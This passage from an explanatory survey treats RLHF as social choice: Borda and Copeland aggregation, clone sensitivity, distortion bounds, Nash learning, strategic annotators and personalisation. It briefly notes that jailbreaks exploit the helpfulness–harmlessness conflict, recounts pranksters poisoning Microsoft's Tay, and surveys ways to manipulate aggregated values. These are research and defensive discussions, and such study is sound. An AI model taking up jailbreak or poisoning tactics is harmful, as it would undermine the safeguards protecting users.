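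$$\sum_{z}\Bigl[\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr) - p(y,z)\Bigr]$$

At the minimum this sum is zero for every reply, so each reply's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. For example, Y's predicted rates are 58 percent against X and 82 percent against Y2. Its actual rates are 40 and 100 percent, which also add up to 140 percent.

Counting every reply as tying with itself adds a half to both its actual and predicted totals. The predicted total for a reply with score *t* is then the sum of σ(*t* − *r(z)*) over all replies *z*. This formula is the same for every reply and rises with *t*, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score.

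Halpern and colleagues trace the core of this argument to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for RLHF, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

If some replies appear in comparisons more often than others, a reply's Borda score becomes its average win rate against the other replies, weighted by how often each of them appears. The ranking therefore depends partly on the procedure that generates the replies, even though that procedure does not reflect anyone's preferences.

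The theorem also covers disagreements that have nothing to do with annotators' values. Anthropic asked some raters to prefer helpful replies and others to prefer harmless ones, and its public dataset combines their comparisons. The reward model does not receive the raters' instructions as input, so fitting it to the combined data amounts to a Borda vote between the two instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

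One advantage of the Borda rule is that it rewards replies that do reasonably well against many others, so it tends to favour compromises over replies that one group loves and another hates. Critics object that it also favours bland replies.

When the developer trains the language model on these scores, the new chance of a reply is, in the ideal case, proportional to its old chance times *e*<sup>*k r(y)*</sup>. The harder the developer optimises, the larger *k* is. If the original model gave X and Y equally often, Y's lead of 0.31 makes it 1.4 times as common as X when *k* is 1, and 21 times as common when *k* is 10. A small error in the scores can therefore dominate the model's behaviour.

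### What majority labels change

Many developers first label each pair with the majority's choice and treat the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting scores to such labels produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each reply by how many others it beats in a majority vote. X beats two replies, Y beats one and Y2 beats none, so X comes first. Using only the majority's choices has reversed the result.

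The labels also don't record the margin, so a 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win. The label would be the same if the two annotators who prefer Y to X had not answered.

Copies can change the Copeland ranking too. Refusal, the warned answer and the plain answer each beat one other reply in the three-way cycle over the branch question, so they tie. If the developer adds a copy of the warned answer that everyone ranks just below the original, refusal and the warned answer have two wins each, while the plain answer still has one.

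### Near-copies

Y overtook X because it beat Y2 five times, while X beat Y2 only three times. Social choice theorists call near-identical options clones, and have long known that the Borda rule is sensitive to them.

Clones, or near-identical options, are rare on ballots but common among generated texts. A language model asked the same question many times tends to produce a few basic answers that vary in wording, length and the order of their points. The developer's sampling and filtering mostly determine how many versions of each answer the annotators see.

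Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding even an exact copy of a reply can change which reply gets the highest score. In their example, three types of people judge replies a, b and c. At first a leads with a Borda total of 1.59, against 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding a second c puts b ahead of a, 2.14 to 2.04. People prefer b to c 64 percent of the time but a to c only 45 percent of the time, so the second c adds more to b's total than to a's.

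Their remedy is to give less weight to replies that have close neighbours. They represent each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight *w(y)* of a reply is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other reply in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both replies:

$$-\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr)$$

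A small extra term discourages extreme scores. When a near-copy is added, it and the original share roughly the weight that the original had alone, and the other scores barely change.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions about art scored highest after clones were added. With the weighted loss, adding clones left the average scores about the same. The test shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but it used simulated annotators and a single prompt, so it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

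The remedy does not make X win in the five-annotator example. If X has weight 1/2 and Y and Y2 have 1/4 each, Y still leads with a weighted win rate of 0.575 to X's 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.57 without weights. The guarantee assumes that people who see almost no difference between two replies choose between them almost at random, but all five annotators reliably choose Y over Y2. Merging the two wordings into one option would remove the lopsided comparison between them, and X would win 3–2.

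Either approach requires someone to decide which replies count as similar. Adding the word "not" can reverse a reply's meaning, but a poor measure of similarity would treat the two versions as clones.

### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda rule at least ranks one reply above another when everyone prefers it, but RLHF is guaranteed to do the same only if the reward model can set each reply's score independently of the others. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the text, so that they can also score replies nobody has rated.

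Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that unanimity can then fail for linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A small example based on their proof has five annotators and six replies. Each reply has two features, length and care, both measured relative to a short reply. Three annotators like length and value care four times as much. The other two want only brevity.

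| Reply | Length | Care | Value to each of the three | Value to each of the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| Long, trimmed | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Medium, trimmed | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, trimmed | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

All five annotators prefer the trimmed short reply to the untrimmed one, two because it is shorter and three because it is slightly more careful. But when all five compare every pair, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their choices gives weights of about 0.22 on length and 0.09 on care, which rank the trimmed reply last.

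The longer replies in this set also tend to be more careful, so a positive weight on length is enough to explain most of the 3–2 majorities. The more careful reply is the shorter one in only one of the fifteen pairs. The two replies in that pair are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the total loss.

The theorem covers a wide range of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Majority labels do not help, because Ge and colleagues also proved that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. They propose a rule that does guarantee unanimity and fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the replies that some set of feature weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins.

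The result was first proved for linear models with fixed features, whereas large reward models learn their features during training. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of reward model in 2026. That rules out a general guarantee, but the practical harm may be modest. The reversal in the table is 0.02 points, between two replies that hardly differ.

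### Why comparisons hide strength of preference

The three-to-two vote for X over Y also leaves out how much each annotator cares. Here are two sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, that could each produce it.

| | Each of the three: X | Each of the three: Y | Each of the two: X | Each of the two: Y | Average: X | Average: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
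| Case 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

If annotators always choose the reply they like better, both cases produce the same data, even though Y is on average nearly twice as good as X in case 1 and less than a third as good in case 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot with the same problem. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

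Noise in people's choices gives a little information about how strong their preferences are, because people choose more consistently when they have a strong preference. A developer who could put the same question to one person many times could work out the strength of that person's preference from the answers. Pooling everyone's answers destroys most of this information. Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the answers favour b over a. Everyone might mildly prefer b, by 0.69 points, or half the people might prefer b by 13.8 points while the other half mildly prefer a, which would make b's average lead about 6.6 points. No amount of pooled data on these two replies can distinguish the two populations.

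### How much can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the consequences can be. They define a training method's distortion as

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the model that the method produces}}$$

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is ever lost. In case 1 above, a model that always gives X achieves 0.36 when 0.70 was possible, a ratio of 1.9.

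Their bounds depend on a number β that measures how reliably people choose the reply with higher utility. A person chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u(x)* − *u(y)*)), where utilities lie between 0 and 1. When β is 5, someone whose utility is 1 for one reply and 0 for the other chooses the better one more than 99 percent of the time.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

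$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. Their proof uses a population in which a few people care a great deal. With β at 5, suppose 9.2 percent of people get utility 1 from one special reply and nothing from the many others. The remaining 90.8 percent get 0.04 from each ordinary reply and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then comes out almost exactly even, because the minority's near-certain votes balance the majority's slight leaning. The special reply has an average utility of 0.092, against 0.036 for the rest, but the data look like coin tosses and no method can find it.

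RLHF can do much worse than this when the developer limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. Suppose annotators see reply c in nearly all their comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it. The scores of replies a and b then depend mainly on how they do against c. A tiny group loves b, while everyone else slightly prefers a to b and likes c best. Because of the tiny group, b can win a few more comparisons against c than a does, and so score higher than a. The limit prevents training from making c common enough to matter, so training shifts the model towards b, which hardly anyone likes. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β.

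In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the replies that annotators compare and the replies that the starting model writes. They analysed a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. When the two sets of replies have the same distribution, this version's distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down, and that the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and the later one considerably weakens the case against RLHF. It also implies that developers can reduce the loss by collecting comparisons of replies that the model actually tends to write.

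### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery assigns each reply a probability of being chosen, rather than a score, so it can reflect a majority cycle. Comparing two lotteries means drawing a reply from each and asking people which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if, on average, no other lottery wins a majority against it.

If one reply beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. So it chooses X in the five-annotator example, with or without Y2. In the cycle over the branch question, where all the majorities are equal, it gives each reply a one-third chance.

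When three options form a cycle with majorities of different sizes, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier election with 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7, so the lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. C, the Borda winner, gets the smallest chance because A beat B by only 1 vote.

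Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the total chance that the lottery picks that answer or one of its copies, but adding near-copies can, however similar they are. Suppose X and Y are exactly tied, and a reworded version of Y gains one more supporter against X. If people also slightly prefer the rewording to Y, it beats both and the lottery always picks it.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to whole language models. The developer first trains a model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. The language model then competes against versions of itself, and training moves it towards an equilibrium in which no rival model's replies would win more than half the comparisons. In practice, developers penalise both competitors for moving too far from the starting model.

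Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator. The proof compares the trained model with the best permitted model. Let *U*<sub>Nash</sub> and *U*<sub>best</sub> be their average utilities. The trained model must win at least half the comparisons, because the best model is one of the rivals it could face. Its win rate is also at most

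$$\frac{1}{2}+\beta\left(\tfrac14\,U_{\text{Nash}}-\ell\,U_{\text{best}}\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{1}{2\beta}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\beta}}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The term in brackets therefore cannot be negative, so *U*<sub>best</sub>/*U*<sub>Nash</sub> is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound above. The table gives the results for large β.

| | No limit on how far training moves the model | With a limit |
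|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per annotator | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF with clipped rewards and matched data (Oko and colleagues) | – | at most a constant times β |

Nash learning has the best worst-case performance, but it does not detect strength of preference either. It favours X in both cases 1 and 2, although Y is far better on average in case 1.

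### What better questions can reveal

Pooled comparisons are limited partly because each annotator is asked so little. An even split between X and Y could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that two camps hold strong opposing views. Two answers from the same person can help distinguish these cases, because members of a camp answer related questions consistently, while indifferent people's answers show no pattern.

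Halpern and colleagues survey recent results of this kind. Under mild assumptions about how preferences depend on features of the replies, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Asking people to pick the best of three replies can provide similar information. The time a person takes to answer may also help, since it can indicate how strong their preference is.

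With this information, a developer could pursue goals other than the highest average utility. Suppose one reply gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, so both average 2. A developer who multiplies utilities instead of adding them would choose the first reply, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. The developer could not make this choice using only pooled single comparisons.

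To use any of this, developers have to record which answers came from the same person, and doing so somewhat reduces people's privacy. They also have to decide whether the average, the product or something else is the right goal.

Developers who have only pooled comparisons can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each reply. On Anthropic's data, the range was wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, exploit this conflict. Judging replies by the low end of the range made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken ones.

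### How far the proofs apply to real models

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair of replies, while in practice most generated replies appear in only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues give error bounds for limited data, but these depend on how often the rarest reply appears. With a million equally common replies, the bound becomes informative only after more than a trillion comparisons. Real reward models need far fewer because they generalise from similar replies, and the theorem does not account for generalisation.

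The distortion results treat each prompt separately and assume that training finds the best possible model for it. They also depend on β, which would have to be estimated for real annotators. A distortion of β/2 is alarming if β is 20 but mild if β is 3. Distortion measures performance on the worst possible population, so a method with a poor bound may still do well with ordinary users.

Developers can check their own models for some of these failures. They can count how often the reward model prefers a reply that every annotator rejected. They can add paraphrases to the training data, refit the reward model and see whether the top answer changes. They can also check whether each kind of reply appears in the comparisons as often as the starting model writes it. Measuring how much utility a model loses takes more work, because developers have to ask people how much the outcome matters to them.

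## False reports and non-participation by the people consulted

The results so far assume that people's answers reflect what they want. But people who care a lot about how an assistant behaves can sometimes get more of what they want by answering falsely, and those who care only a little may skip the questions or answer them without reading the assistant's replies.

### A lie that pays

Suppose four annotators compare three replies to the question about the branch near a power line: a refusal, an answer with a warning, and a plain answer. Two annotators like the refusal best, two like the answer with a warning best, and all four rank the plain answer last. RLHF in effect ranks replies by their total pairwise wins. If the annotators report their preferences honestly, the refusal and the answer with a warning get six wins each, and the plain answer gets none.

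Now one of the annotators who favour refusal claims to prefer the plain answer to the warned one. The warned answer then has one fewer win, and refusal alone comes first.

The other side can do the same to refusal. Suppose the assistant always gives the top-scoring reply and picks at random when replies tie. Each annotator values their favourite reply at 10, the other side's favourite at 4 and the plain answer at 0. The payoffs below assume that the two annotators on each side act together, and the refusal side's payoff is listed first.

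| | Warned-answer side is honest | Warned-answer side lies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal side is honest | 7 and 7 | 4 and 10 |
| Refusal side lies | 10 and 4 | 4.7 and 4.7 |

Each side does better by lying, whatever the other side does, so this is a social dilemma. When both sides lie, the three replies tie at four wins each, and a third of the people who ask get the instructions that every annotator considers worst.

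Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that almost every voting rule invites such lies. Their theorem covers any rule that meets four conditions:

- It picks a single winner from people's rankings.
- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- At least three options can win.
- No single person always gets their first choice.

No such rule is strategyproof, because under some combination of rankings one person can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. The strategyproof ones are lotteries over two kinds of rule: those in which one person controls the outcome, and those that can produce only two outcomes.

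The theorem does not show how often lying benefits the liar, who needs some idea of how other people will answer. The annotator who favoured refusal would have gained nothing by lying if the answer with a warning had been ten wins ahead.

The conditions also suggest two ways to prevent strategic false reports. One is to offer only two options, which makes a majority vote strategyproof because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. The other is to ask questions on which people have single-peaked preferences and use the median answer. Suppose five people want a warning of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 sentences. If the developer uses the average, the person who wants 9 can get it by asking for 38. Asking for 38 doesn't change the median, which is 2. The person who wants 1 sentence can move the median only by asking for more than 2, which gives them a worse result.

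### One annotator against all the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to model training. They assume that each annotator values a reply by its features, giving each feature a personal weight, and that the developer knows who gave which answers. They prove that two methods designed for annotators who disagree are not strategyproof: Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximizes average utility with a cautious allowance for estimation error, and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator.

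The proof for Pessimistic Social Welfare needs only two annotators and two replies. One annotator cares only about detail and the other only about caution. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. If both annotators answer honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins and the annotator who likes detail gets 0.5. If that annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5. B then wins, and the liar gets 0.75. Almost the same example shows that an annotator can also gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF.

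A liar can do far more damage with a feature nobody cares about. Suppose ten annotators put a weight of 1 on usefulness, an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on jokes, and the method accepts weights of up to 10. The eleventh claims to put a weight of 10 on bullet points.

| | Usefulness | Jokes | Bullet points | True total value | Total value after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
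| Reply B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Reply B wins because the lying annotator's maximum weight matches the other ten annotators' real weights combined, even though the reply is useless to those ten and offers the liar barely a joke. A lower limit on each person's weight would weaken this tactic. The liar never has to state a number, because the Bradley-Terry model infers strong preferences from consistent choices. An annotator who always picks the reply with more bullet points therefore appears to care intensely about bullet points.

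However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for *k* annotators can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule, which by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem must follow a dictator or choose between only two options. With five annotators, the dictator's favourite reply might be worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else, while another reply is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to each of the others. A rule that follows the dictator picks the first reply, so the group gets a total of 1 instead of 4.99.

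Their own method avoids this by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight on each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within the medians' margin of error. If the median weight on caution is positive, the model becomes as cautious as possible, and if it is negative, as incautious as possible. An annotator who wants more caution cannot turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because their honest weight is already positive.

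This method is strategyproof when the weights are known exactly, but annotators can still gain slightly by lying when the weights are estimated from comparisons. The upper limit on those gains halves when each annotator answers four times as many questions, provided the questions cover the whole range of things the model might do.

The assumption that features are independent is hard to satisfy, since a more detailed answer about cutting a branch near a power line is usually also more dangerous. Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best possible average as the numbers of annotators and answers grow, but this requires the median weight to be close to the average weight. If 60 percent of people put a weight of −0.1 on mentioning a student grant and 40 percent put a weight of 1 on it, the average is 0.34. The median stays at −0.1 however many people take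 part, so the model never mentions the grant.

Developers could instead use payments to discourage lying. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask annotators to distribute probability across several replies, and charge them in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that such payments are often impractical.

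### Many small votes

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat a model's behaviour as a large number of choices between two replies. On question *z*, let α<sub>*z*</sub> be the difference between the two replies' features, and let *p<sub>z</sub>* be the chance that the model gives the first reply. A person with feature weights θ<sub>*n*</sub> values the first reply above the second by θ<sub>*n*</sub> · α<sub>*z*</sub>. Compared with a coin toss, the model therefore gives that person (*p<sub>z</sub>* − ½) times this amount. The person's weights are the same on every question, so they can come outside the average:

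$$U_n=\theta_n\cdot\psi,\qquad \psi=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\left(p_z-\tfrac12\right)\alpha_z\right]$$

The impact vector ψ is the average shift the model causes in each feature, compared with tossing a coin. Each person's welfare is linear in ψ, because it is the sum of these shifts, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. If a model's impact is +0.2 on detail and −0.3 on caution, someone with a weight of 1 on both loses 0.1, while someone with a weight of 2 on detail and 1 on caution gains 0.1.

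Under voting by issue, people vote on each question separately, and an extra vote for a reply never makes the model less likely to give it. This method is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by voting falsely, because a person's welfare is a sum over questions and a false vote on any question can only help the reply they like less. People also cannot exaggerate, because a vote records which reply they prefer but not how strongly. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because it requires the rule to handle every possible ranking of the outcomes, and here the only possible rankings are those that come from adding up preferences across questions.

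In a random dictatorship, the model follows one randomly chosen person, or a new one for each question. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answers matter only if that person is drawn, and then they want the model to follow their true preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

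Ordinary pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as answering each question the way a randomly drawn annotator would, provided training and use involve the same mix of questions. When annotators always choose the reply they prefer, this is voting by issue, and they gain nothing by lying. When their choices are noisy, an annotator gains by choosing more consistently than they would if they were honest.

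The four annotators in the example gained by lying, even though their choices had no noise, because their assistant always gave the top-scoring reply. It never had to choose between the warned and the plain answer, so lying about that pair had no downside. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, by contrast, the model sometimes has to make that choice, and the lie makes it choose the plain answer more often. Developers who train a model hard towards the highest scores can therefore lose this protection against lying.

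Random dictatorship ignores how much people care, so in the worst case it loses almost all the achievable welfare. To test it on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to people's choices in four datasets. One dataset covered choices between kidney patients, another between recipients of donated food, a third between replies from language models, and the fourth between groups of characters in trolley problems, where a vehicle must hit one group or the other. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, so 0.6 means an average split of 80–20.

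| Dataset | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Other choices the fitted weights predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model replies | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predicted people's other choices only slightly better than chance, and some of the apparent disagreement may be estimation error. These calculations estimate the loss from using a strategyproof rule, but they assume the recorded choices are honest, so they do not test whether people lie.

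### Learning from people's own work

People have less reason to mislead a system if they lose something by doing so. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) analyses games in which one AI system serves several people whose preferences it has to learn. In the main case, the people first do some work for their own benefit while a robot watches. The robot then acts to increase everyone's total benefit.

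Suppose residents spend a morning tidying a park, and a robot continues in the afternoon. A resident who slightly prefers weeding to collecting litter could weed all morning to influence the robot, but would then have to put up with the litter. Each person *i* chooses their work τ<sub>*i*</sub> to maximise

$$\beta\,R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\right]$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the person's reward and β measures how much their own work matters compared with the robot's. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, misleading work costs at least β and can gain at most *M*. Honesty is therefore best whenever β is larger than *M*, whatever rule the robot uses to combine preferences.

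Smaller values of β also help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where the option with the most votes wins. For a third of possible preferences, the best vote depends on what the others do. If people's own actions matter as much to them as the group's choice, that share falls to a ninth. In an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people and a robot on a small grid. One person did best by acting honestly when the other had partly similar tastes, and by misleading the robot when their tastes had nothing in common.

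Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from messages that people could send without risk to themselves. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. They are probably right, but people also take a risk when they express honest but unpopular views from a work account, so a system that learned from such accounts might never receive justified complaints.

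Annotation lacks this safeguard because annotators are seldom affected by the replies they choose. Users who pick one of two replies and then rely on it have a little more at stake.

### Manipulation before anyone answers

A strategyproof rule protects only against false answers from a fixed group of people. Seth Baum, in a survey for GCRI, counts as manipulation any action that changes society's aggregate values in the manipulator's favour, including actions taken before anyone answers a question.

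Some of these actions are taken by the designers, who can give a say only to likely allies, ask loaded questions, or weight groups the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. They can also influence the result without appearing to do anything improper, because several ways of choosing participants and combining answers are ethically defensible. Designers can work out which one produces the result they want and then defend it on principle.

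Outsiders can hack the system, deceive its designers, tell opponents the wrong date for a vote, or spread disinformation. Baum also imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. If the first builds a powerful system that follows the values of everyone alive, the second has a reason to kill the first country's population, because the system would then follow only the survivors' values.

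Baum's evidence comes from elections and political history, since few AI systems that follow aggregate values exist outside research. It therefore supports the range of methods better than the likelihood that anyone will use them on AI. His definition also covers influence that most people welcome, such as moral education and honest persuasion. Baum argues that society's aggregate values cannot be the standard for telling good influence from bad, because the influence changes those values.

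### The price of a careful answer

Honest answers are of little use if people give them without thinking. Suppose 10,001 residents vote on which of two replies is safer. They all want the safer one, and getting it is worth $100 to each. A resident who reads both replies properly picks the safer one 60 percent of the time, but reading takes ten minutes, which the resident values at $3. A resident who clicks at random is right half the time.

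One resident's answer matters only if the other 10,000 votes tie. If everyone else clicks at random, the chance of a tie is about 0.8 percent. Reading properly then raises the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, so the resident's expected gain is

$$0.008\times 0.1\times \$100 = \$0.08$$

which is far less than $3. If everyone else reads properly, a tie is practically impossible and the gain is close to zero. Clicking at random therefore pays whatever the others do. Yet if all the residents read the replies, the majority would almost certainly be right, and each resident would gain $50 for an effort worth $3.

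Careful feedback is a public good in this example. One careful answer is worth 8 cents to the person who gives it, but about $800 to all the residents together. Anthony Downs used similar reasoning in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) to explain why many voters stay poorly informed.

The calculation suggests that people are more likely to take part if they have unusually strong views, a financial interest or free time, or if they enjoy answering questions. It underestimates how many people take part, since some answer out of duty or curiosity, just as people vote in national elections. It is better at predicting who will be missing, such as busy people with mild opinions.

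Paying people increases participation, but it doesn't make them careful. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison does best by giving the quickest answer that the developer will accept, so developers need some way to check the quality of answers. *Users as Annotators*, a 2025 paper, proposes showing users replies from two models, one of which the developer knows to be better, and giving more weight to the answers of users who often prefer the better model's replies. This can catch random clicking, but it could also penalise people who have good reasons to prefer the other model's replies.

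Each answer has more influence in a smaller group. If the city asks 101 residents instead of 10,001, a resident's gain from reading properly rises from 8 cents to about 80 cents, and the city can cover the rest of the $3 and check that people read the replies. A majority of 101 careful readers is right about 98 percent of the time, while a majority of 10,001 people who click at random is right half the time.

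In a large pool where everyone has one vote per question, a lie is as unlikely to change the result as a careful answer, so few people have much reason to work out a clever lie. Lying is a greater danger in small panels, under rules that let one person exaggerate, and where someone controls many accounts.

Many groups lack the shared goal that the residents in this example have, so taking part does not always help the other members. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured one person's effect on another by training a model with and without the first person's answers and comparing the second person's welfare. In the language-model data, they tested a rule that limits how much the model may harm anyone. Including one of the few people this rule protected made nearly everyone else worse off. When people disagree, the number who answer therefore matters less than whether they resemble those who don't.

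### What is known about real annotators

Unreliable answers are better documented than calculated lies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to people who have no settled opinion, form one on the spot, or understand the question differently. Annotators who decided that careful reading wasn't worth the effort could produce similar data, but the result doesn't confirm that any did.

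Claims about strategic annotators mostly rest on theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, citing Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that Borda-style aggregation can reward misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) states that recent studies find workers may misreport to increase their influence or pay. But three of the four works it cites for this propose payment schemes to make workers truthful, which is different from observing workers misreport.

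Paid annotators also lack most of what they would need to lie successfully. They seldom know how the developer will combine their answers, they cannot see what others have chosen, and many will never use the finished model. By contrast, the pranksters who targeted Tay could see the effect of their messages within hours and enjoyed the result. People who rig votes in public rankings of AI models have similar advantages, and often a commercial motive.

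## When every user has an assistant of their own

If every resident had an assistant that followed only that resident's wishes, residents would have no reason to lie about their preferences, and the city would have no votes to combine. Gârbacea (2026) argues for something close to this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Training on pooled feedback fits a model to an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators like direct replies and 40 percent like careful caveats, the pooled model is direct with everyone. A personalised model could instead learn from each person's past conversations, or add a small set of parameters for each user to a shared model.

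### Private matters and shared ones

Gârbacea calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody. This is true of most of the paper's examples, such as formality, technical depth and length. Ruth can have a polite assistant and Leo a crude one, and as long as neither minds what the other reads, they don't need to choose one style by vote. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. These scores measure how well a model suits its own user, which is a good test for tone but leaves out any effect on other people.

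Personalisation doesn't resolve conflicting preferences when users share the outcome. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Rita and Robert, who are meeting for dinner. Rita loves Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian. Each has an assistant with perfect information about their tastes, but the two friends still have to eat in the same restaurant.

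Many requests affect people other than the user. If a resident follows a plain answer about sawing off a branch and brings down the power line, the whole street loses electricity. Someone who gets only news that suits their views still helps decide elections for everyone else. Halpern and colleagues report calls to limit personalisation because it can narrow what people read and reinforce their views. Gârbacea also proposes limits, in the form of "bounded personalization" within safety rules that apply to everyone. But people would have to agree on those rules, and the three groups who disagreed about the branch question would also disagree about whether a plain answer breaks them.

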